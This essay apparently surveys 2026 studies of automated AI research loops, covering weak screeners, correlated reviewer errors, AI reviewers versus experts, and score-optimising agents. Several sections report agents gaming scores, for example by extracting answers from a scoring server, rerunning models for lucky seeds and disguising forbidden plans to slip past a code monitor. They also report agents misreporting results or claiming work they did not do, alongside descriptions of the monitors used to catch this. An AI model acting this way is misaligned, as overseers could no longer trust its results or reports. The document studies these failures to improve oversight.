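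A weak screener should sort attempts without changing them. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had weaker models review stronger models' answers and return corrected ones. The result was significantly worse than the stronger model's own answer in 22 of 48 pairings and better in only 8. When the weaker model could solve a question that the stronger one got wrong, the final answer was right only 17% of the time, because the reviewer mostly followed the stronger model's answer. Choosing between two independently written answers was more accurate and cheaper than review.

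Some flaws, such as a missing control experiment, leave little trace in a report, and AI reviewers in the planted-error study struggled with these omissions. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, points out that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect invented results or methods that differ from the code. Giving the screener the code and logs should help it detect these problems. Novelty is harder to check, as the dispute over credit for OpenAI's August results showed. No test can establish a result's importance during screening, because that depends partly on what other researchers later do with it. The attempts a lab would most regret losing may be ones whose value only a strong model or an expert can recognize.

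### Shared errors

A lab can require each attempt to pass the screener twice. If the verdicts are independent, only 0.25% of bad attempts pass both times. People then receive 64 good attempts and 25 bad ones, a precision of 72%. But the same flaw may fool the screener twice. If a single verdict passes a share f of bad attempts and two verdicts have a correlation of r, both pass a bad attempt with probability f² + r × f × (1 − f). With perfect correlation, this equals f, so the second verdict screens out no more bad attempts than the first. With a correlation of 0.3 for good and bad attempts alike, 69 good attempts and 166 bad ones pass, and precision is only 29%.

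*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows how this error grows with the number of checks. In its synthetic example, half of all answers are correct and each check wrongly passes 30% of the others. If the checks were independent, about 6 in a million answers that survived ten of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the true figure is 1.8%, about 3,000 times higher. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the checker tends to miss. In the 10,000-attempt example, if 1% of bad attempts have a flaw that the screener never detects, those 99 attempts will survive any number of checks. Precision then cannot exceed about 50%, even if the screener passes every good attempt.

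Real judges do share errors to this extent on some tasks. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to the competition maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking nine votes instead of one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the GPQA science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most judges, nine votes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

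Han mainly recommends making the checks more different from the generator and from each other, by using another model family or another source of evidence. A separate screener has some advantage over self-review. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. But Kim and colleagues' results on models from the same company suggest that a lab's own budget model is only a partial substitute for an independent judge. Rerunning the experiment is probably a better second check than asking another language model to read the same report.

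### Votes, staged screening and cost

A lab can also have a cheap screener reject work it rates as very likely wrong, accept work it rates as very likely right, and send the rest to a stronger model. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that this is the best policy if the screener's probabilities are accurate. But accurate probabilities are not enough. If 1% of attempts are good, a screener that gives every attempt a 1% chance of being good is right on average but can't separate the good attempts from the bad ones.

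Li and colleagues tested such a system with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. On 1,610 pairs of answers, it sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder sets of questions, it had to send 74% of cases to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, and saved only a quarter of the cost. Research reports are probably closer to the harder case. Rao and Callison-Burch, who also put Jev first, found that staging mainly saved money. Even with ideal cut-offs, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

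Adding further stages seems to help little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that two-model systems were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than a single model, while longer chains added at most 0.43 points.

The table shows these designs applied to the 10,000 attempts. Costs are based on the prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page and again assume 50,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per verdict. The accuracy figures are invented. Haiku 5.5 has the sensitivity and specificity used so far, and Fable 5.2 has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In the staged design, Haiku rejects 8,000 attempts, including 5 good ones, and Fable reads the other 2,000.

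| Design | Model fees | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | Precision | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Haiku verdict | $55 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 288 hours |
| Majority of three Haiku votes, independent errors | $165 | 90 | 72 | 56% | 81 hours |
| Majority of three Haiku votes, correlation of 0.3 | $165 | 84 | 335 | 20% | 210 hours |
| One Fable verdict on everything | $4,400 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 144 hours |
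| Haiku, then Fable on 2,000, independent errors | $935 | 86 | 38 | 69% | 62 hours |
| Haiku, then Fable on 2,000, Haiku catches none of Fable's false passes | $935 | 86 | 198 | 30% | 142 hours |

Anthropic's batch service halves these fees for work that can wait. Longer documents cost more. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens, which would put Haiku in its higher price band.

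In most of these designs, human time is worth far more than the fees. Having Fable read everything costs $4,345 more than having Haiku do it, but saves people about 144 hours. That is worth the money if an hour of a researcher's time is worth more than about $30, even before counting the ten extra good results. Using a weak screener alone makes financial sense only if the strong model is hardly more accurate or the lab cannot spare the computing power. Staging is the better compromise here because it gives nearly the same result as Fable alone for about a fifth of the price, even if Haiku catches none of the bad attempts that fool Fable.

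Staging does not recover the good attempts that the cheap model confidently rejects, but the strong model can help estimate how many there are. Fable could read a random 1,300 of the 9,425 rejects from the single-verdict design for $572, while people would need 650 hours. If its errors were independent of Haiku's, Fable would pass about 28 of the 1,300, which people could read in 14 hours, and two or three of those would be good. If Fable made the same errors as Haiku, it would reject the same good attempts, and the lab would wrongly conclude that it was missing very few.

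## How AI reviewers compare with human experts and with running the code

Several studies have tested AI reviewers on whole research papers, including hundreds written by AI agents. Some reviewers read only the paper, some can also open the code and logs, and a few run the code. The studies rarely vary the reviewer's capability on its own, so their results tell us more about what a reviewer needs to see than about how capable it has to be.

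### Reviewers that read only the paper

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer is the closest published match to a weak screener. In the later version of the system, OpenAI's o3 proposed ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. The reviewer ran on o4-mini, a smaller model that Lu and colleagues chose for its low cost. It reviews each paper five times and merges the reviews into one accept-or-reject decision.

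Lu and colleagues tested an AI reviewer on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human figure was also 66%, based on an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees judged the same papers.

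The AI reviewer thus looks about as accurate as a human committee, but it tends to accept bad papers, while committees tend to reject good ones. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. For the human committees, the two figures were 17% and 52%. In a research loop where good attempts are rare, accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work.

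Lu and colleagues, rather than this AI reviewer, chose the three papers they submitted to an ICLR workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as agreed in advance, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

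Earlier in the process, a weaker model, GPT-4o, helped pick which of Claude Sonnet 4's experiments to develop further. Papers scored higher when the system ran more experiments, but those scores came from the automated reviewer, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4o chose well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied another reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), a public service that scores papers on ICLR's scale. SAR gave 100 accepted ICLR papers an average score of 5.59 and 100 rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. The human gap is partly due to the conference basing its decisions on those reviews, but SAR's gap is still very small. SAR doesn't state whether a paper should be accepted, so the researchers read its reviews and classified each as an acceptance or a rejection. By their count, SAR accepted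 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

They then had three agents write 117 computer-science papers for about $9 each. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (K2.5). SAR gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, about the same as a typical ICLR submission. After inspecting the papers and their code, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 was good enough for a top conference.

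SAR accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, or about 23 of the 117. It therefore rejected a larger share of the agents' papers than of the human papers that had been rejected, but its specificity fell from 95% on Kimi Code, the lowest-scoring agent, to 59% on Claude Code, the highest-scoring. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with maths answers. SAR's description does not name its underlying model, so it is unclear whether SAR was weaker or stronger than the agents.

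### The FARS papers

The largest set of expert reviews of machine-written AI research covers papers from FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma. FARS ran for 417 hours and produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. Analemma kept the weak papers and negative results, so the papers are much closer to a research loop's raw output than a few chosen examples would be.

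According to *FARS*, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, using a scale from 0 to 10 on which 6 meant acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23, and no reviewer gave any paper more than a 6. SAR gave 165 of the papers a much higher average of 5.00, but only 1.8% of them reached 6, compared with 11.4% of the papers reviewed by humans.

SAR's scores cluster around 5, so a reviewer can have a high average and still pass very few papers at a fixed cut-off. The human figure is also less reliable because 14 of the 16 papers that reached 6 had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only 2 averaged 6. Counting only these papers suggests a base rate of about 2%, under a standard that didn't penalise papers for being short.

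Whether SAR would make a good screener depends on whether it ranks papers in roughly the same order as experts do, which the averages do not show. There is some reason to doubt that it does. The experts' overall ratings correlated more strongly with a paper's contribution (0.74) than with its presentation (0.45), while Zhang and colleagues found that SAR rewarded polished framing. Here too, it is unclear whether the reviewer was weaker than the author models.

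Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, used AI reviewers as its first filter. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, 2025) describes it as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I.*, the AI reviewers cut 315 submissions to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48. We can't tell from these numbers how many of the 235 rejected papers were good. One of the three prize-winning papers investigated whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

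### The measured accuracies at large volume

The earlier example had 10,000 attempts, 1% of them good, and people who took half an hour to read each report. The table applies the same precision formula to measured accuracies. The third row combines SAR's sensitivity on human-written papers with its specificity on the 117 agent-written papers.

| Reviewer | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | Precision | Human reading time |
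|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's reviewer, 2025 ICLR papers | 83 | 5,148 | 1.6% | 2,616 hours |
| SAR, ICLR papers | 76 | 5,148 | 1.5% | 2,612 hours |
| SAR, with its specificity on agents' papers | 76 | 1,946 | 3.8% | 1,011 hours |
| Human committee, NeurIPS papers | 48 | 1,683 | 2.8% | 866 hours |

With either AI reviewer, people would still have to read at least a fifth of all the reports, and more than 96% of what they read would be bad. The AI Scientist's reviewer passes 5,231 attempts, of which 83 are good. The same number chosen at random would include about 52 good ones, so the reviewer helps people find about 60% more good attempts for the same amount of reading. But its precision is 1.6%, far below the 13.9% in the invented example. Even at a base rate of 9%, roughly that of OpenAI's October run, its precision would be only 13.6%.

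These estimates may be too pessimistic. Conference decisions are a noisy measure of quality, and the two NeurIPS committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, so even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes. Many bad attempts in a loop will also be worse than a typical rejected conference paper, and easier to spot. On the other hand, SAR passed 41% of the papers by its highest-scoring author, and at that pass rate its precision would be 1.8%.

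Sensitivity is the more uncertain half of the calculation. The researchers measured it on good human-written papers, because the agents wrote hardly any good ones. A reviewer could be much worse at recognising a good machine-written result, and these studies would not have revealed it.

### Reviewers that can open the code and logs

Zhang and colleagues also had the three agents that wrote the 117 papers review all of them, including their own, with access to the code, logs and results. Overall, the reviewers were therefore as strong as the authors. Claude Code's papers scored 0.85 points lower than they had with SAR, Codex's 0.42 lower and Kimi Code's 0.86 lower. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09.

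The researchers' own inspection supports the change. The reported results or methods did not match the files in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A lab that screened by SAR's scores would have favoured the agent that wrote more polished papers over the one that wrote more reliable papers.

Human experts also find such problems when they have the files. The FARS reviewers could check each paper against its code and raw data, and they recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. These problems appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a score of 0, but in only 2% of those that gave a 6.

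*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger reviewer. Scientists connected with American national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and set the conditions each had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also scored highest of the nine agents, so it was at least as strong as the agents it judged. It checked each paper, along with its code and logs, four times.

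None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its code, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Judging the submissions by checking their files took 63 hours of running time, about 3% of the 1,943 hours it took to produce them.

GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its own 15 submissions on integrity, more than it passed for any other agent, so it may have favoured itself. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had another company's model rejudge 30 of the submissions. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many of the submissions as GPT-6 Astra had. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't fully explain the ranking, but the number of failures depends heavily on the judge, even when the judge has all the files.

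The agents were poor at checking their own work. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs by hand and found that in 58 the agent had accepted its own work too readily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its launch program. It then checked for completeness against that program's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A screener could catch the omission by comparing the results with the plan, but not by reading the final check alone.

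Some of this checking can be done with a weaker model or no model at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from the agents' papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Simply searching the files for a reported number is a bad test because it accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

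One program also checks whether the text around a number matches its source. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 (92%) to be traceable. But it certified only 23% of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A lab could use such a program to confirm numbers cheaply, as long as it did not reject a report just because the program failed to confirm a claim.

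### Running the code

Agents in CodeScientist, a 2025 system, ran hundreds of experiments in code and reported 19 candidate discoveries. Only 6 passed external and internal validation, according to *FARS*. Running the code successfully was therefore not enough to show that a finding was right or new.

The best comparison of reading papers with running their code comes from a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing papers. Maier (2026) describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which made them fairly cheap to repeat.

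One laboratory's AI agents founded a journal, whose 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or less than 4 cents each. The referees were therefore probably cheaper models than many of the authors, though their relative strength is uncertain. Referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors now stated the limitation openly. If every objection meant rejection, these referees would have passed 5 of the faulty drafts and 6 of the corrected ones. They would have been barely better than chance at telling the two apart, although 16 pairs is a small sample.

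Reading the code worked much better in one episode. When a shortage of credits stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

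Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' saved data. Testing the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and testing the minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). Rejecting every paper that received a major criticism would therefore have discarded many conclusions that survived the test, but ignoring the criticisms would have let many false ones through.

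Rerunning a study can also be part of the loop. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a reviewer from a different model family rerun each study from its records before the author agent revised the paper. Each of the five final runs produced a paper whose results could be recomputed on a laptop. Outside AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, but they read only the text. Given how SAR performed, their ratings are weaker evidence of quality than the reruns are. Fujimura does not state in the abstract whether the reviewer model was stronger or weaker than the author model.

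### Rigour, novelty and what to keep

The 936-agent study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the texts with the authorship hidden. For experimental rigour, they gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 and the human preprints 7.00, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Most of the agents ran on another company's models, so it is hard to class the Gemini models as weaker or stronger than the agents.

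The rigour score deserves some scepticism because the judges could not see the code, and running it overturned many of the agents' conclusions. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The Gemini judges scored the human papers only slightly higher than the agents' on novelty, at 7.45 against 7.05, but a closer look at what the papers contributed found a much larger gap. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier, who gives the human figure as 90%, says the comparison covered 125 agent studies of continual learning (how models can keep learning without forgetting) and 166 papers accepted by major conferences.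 Because the human papers had already passed peer review, the gap probably overstates the difference between agents and typical researchers. Still, it is so much wider than the gap in scores that a lab should not rely on a text-only novelty score to find original work.

Running the code does not solve this problem, because a correct experiment can still be a small variation on an old one. It also does not stop an agent from misreading a correct result. The study included 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, and 68% of them presented this as proof that there was no effect.

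For a research loop, the evidence favours using a cheap model to find possible flaws and running code to test them. A rejection based on reading alone is too unreliable to be final. Many tests need only the saved outputs, so a lab could afford to run them on thousands of attempts and repeat large training runs only for the few results it might act on. People would then have to decide which confirmed results were important. In the 936-agent study, they had to go through the finished papers themselves to find the ones worth attention.

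## Experiments in which AI agents improve a measurable score

If a program can score every result, a research loop does not need a model to judge which attempts are good. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents such problems, most of them about training small language models. The agents often beat the human baselines. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and some of their best methods did not work elsewhere.

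### How the experiments work

Each experiment is a research loop in which a program scores every result. The agents get a fixed budget of time or computing power and often work in parallel, with access to one another's results. The models they train are usually small, so one attempt takes minutes or hours. People then look mainly at the highest-scoring results.

A score becomes less reliable when agents optimise for it, so researchers also check the results on a held-out test that the agents should not see during their search. How well researchers protected this test varies a lot between experiments.

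### A weak model teaching a strong one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's 800-hour project from April 2026, mentioned earlier. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

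The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. It labelled training examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and some of its labels were wrong. The strong student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had to do better than its teacher without seeing the correct labels. The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

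Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 75% then has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents because they had far more hours and could invent new methods. One of the agents' unusual methods kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. It scored 0.75.

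Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code to a shared store. Sharing worked best when every agent had a local copy of all the findings to browse, because keyword searches only turned up what an agent already knew to look for. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas and made much slower progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In early trials, a fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

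The agents gamed the score in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one. Others extracted the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about from the scoring server, by changing only one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

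Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten across hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Unlimited submissions also make the 0.97 less impressive. The agents did not train on the test examples, but they saw their test score after every submission and could use it to guide their search. The results on other data are more informative. After the researchers retuned the settings of the agents' best method, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

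The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored only 0.78. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but not whether the best one would also have failed. The researchers suspect that the method had too weak a signal because they had asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way.

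### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), closed several of these loopholes. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

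Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked that the code did not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model. The agent never saw the test questions.

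Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. If the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, the method scores zero overall, so agents had to improve the behaviour across all the benchmarks.

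| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups affect what it writes | 60% |
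| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though none of these had more than 14 billion parameters. The methods also did well in nearly all tests with Petri, an open-source tool for provoking bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

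Having several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so it made the model worse on one of them. Three larger teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark, and their methods also made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks the teams had not seen.

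The top-ranked methods did little or no better than methods from the middle of the ranking. For deception, Chen and colleagues used Petri to rate the untrained model at 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. The researchers tested only four methods for each of these two failures, but the pattern fits the earlier point that picking the highest score from a large pool widens the gap between score and quality.

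The study's claim that the methods largely preserved general capability is weaker than it sounds. A method failed the capability check only if its score on a general test was clearly below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten scores fell.

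### The human researchers

The study also recruited 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures and had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not run their ideas, see a score or make changes. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check, and some of these problems might have been easy to fix after a first run. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. At a steady pace, they would have tried about 20 methods in the 6.4 hours it took to beat the best of about four human ideas. The comparison is better evidence of the value of cheap repetition than of who has better ideas.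 An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

One widely visible comparison by Anthropic exaggerates the agents' advantage on deception because it sets their best methods against the average human idea. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But Anthropic describes the agents' best method as performing only 20% better than the best human idea.

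Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Thirty new runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as thirty runs without one. An experiment on jailbreaks suggests why. Five agents that each started with a different human idea produced more varied methods at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods. Each team then settled into one family of methods, whether or not it had started with human ideas.

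The agents may also have needed no hint, because they had all read the same survey of the literature. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents were also free to drop the human idea after a fair trial. Agents can apparently find a good direction for themselves on well-studied problems, but the experiment does not show that human ideas are useless. In the April study, different starting directions helped a great deal.

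### Cheating and how to catch it

After the August runs, the researchers had models search 1,601 transcripts for cheating, using the staged design discussed earlier. Anthropic's summary credits the monitoring to Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, but according to the appendix of the full report, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcripts first. It scored each part of a transcript for suspicion from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 on any part was enough to flag the whole transcript. Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full.

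The check found cheating attempts in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it copied the format of a benchmark in the training data, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the code monitor. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its ranking, and none became a reported method.

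The true rate could be higher, because Sonnet 5 may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's plans to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

Agents cheat far more often when a shortcut is easily available. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks and tested seven frontier agents. In one task, the same imaginary people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up their past values instead of learning to predict them, which raised its public score but didn't help on a held-out test with new people or devices. Model judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used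 in the April study, had the highest rate, at 76.1%.

Some of these runs arguably broke no rule, since half the prompts asked for a high score without mentioning validity. But when the prompt warned against such shortcuts, the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents showed in most of their hacked runs that they recognised the problem. A held-out test was much more useful than the warning. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the typical error of a hacked run was about 1.0 higher on the held-out test than on the public one, versus 0.01 for the other runs.

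In the August study, agents could not see the test data and a monitor blocked code that broke the rules before it could run, whereas Prasad and colleagues deliberately made a shortcut available to every agent. The difference between their result and the August study's 2.4% therefore does not show that Opus 4.8 is more honest.

### A weaker model as gatekeeper and trainer

In a side experiment of the August study, Sonnet 5 acted as a screener for Opus 4.8. Agents could train a method only if Sonnet 5 judged it surprising enough, and they could resubmit as often as they liked. Model judges' novelty ratings of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the Petri tests, the new winner was much safer than the old one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A weaker model can therefore move a stronger one away from its usual ideas,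 but the new ideas are not reliably better. Some of the increase in novelty may also be due to agents rewording proposals until Sonnet 5 accepted them. Sonnet 5 judged plans, whereas the screener in a full research loop judges finished results.

The test closest to recursion also used Sonnet 5. The researchers asked it to fix all ten failures in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods, and Petri scored the results.

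In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 built its winning dataset of only about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is generous because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, the checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and production training has to do much more than fix ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

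The experiment shows one model improving a slightly stronger one with little human involvement, which is an important part of a recursive loop. But the improved checkpoint did not go on to do research itself. Sonnet 5 also improved the checkpoint's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so the result is not evidence that such loops speed up capability gains.

### Hundreds of ideas in parallel

A lab could make a loop recursive more directly by training the generator on the results of its own attempts. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) compared this approach with a search that left the generator unchanged. Its system turned written ideas into code, ran the experiments in parallel and returned the scores. One task was to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems. The other was to train a small language model to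 a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

The search was evolutionary. In each round, the generator received earlier ideas and their results. It combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and also wrote completely different ones. As the search went on, it did more combining and less exploring. Each model produced 500 ideas for the maths task and 800 for the speed task.

On maths, the best idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. The 0.6-point lead means little because 69.4% was the best result from hundreds of ideas and was measured on the same questions that guided the search. On the speed task, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

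In a test with GPT-5, the search did better than the same number of independent ideas, so the model was learning something from earlier results. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over later rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early. Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning maths result in an early round by finding that a simpler training formula worked better and then tuning the settings around it.

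The other approach was reinforcement learning, which changed the generator itself, an open model called Qwen3-30B, so that high-scoring ideas became more likely. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not. On the speed task, two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved copies of the model.

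The scoring explains much of this collapse. An idea scored zero if its code failed, and ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The generator could therefore raise its average score by reasoning less and repeating safe ideas, even though one breakthrough in research can be worth more than a hundred safe improvements. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning and more varied ideas, but saw no clear benefit before they stopped these trials early.

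A stronger generator or a better training method might avoid the problem. Still, it is a warning for any lab considering training its generator on attempts that passed screening. Such training would probably raise the base rate, and with it the screener's precision, but the loop could stop producing the unusual attempts that are most worth finding.

### From a good score to good research

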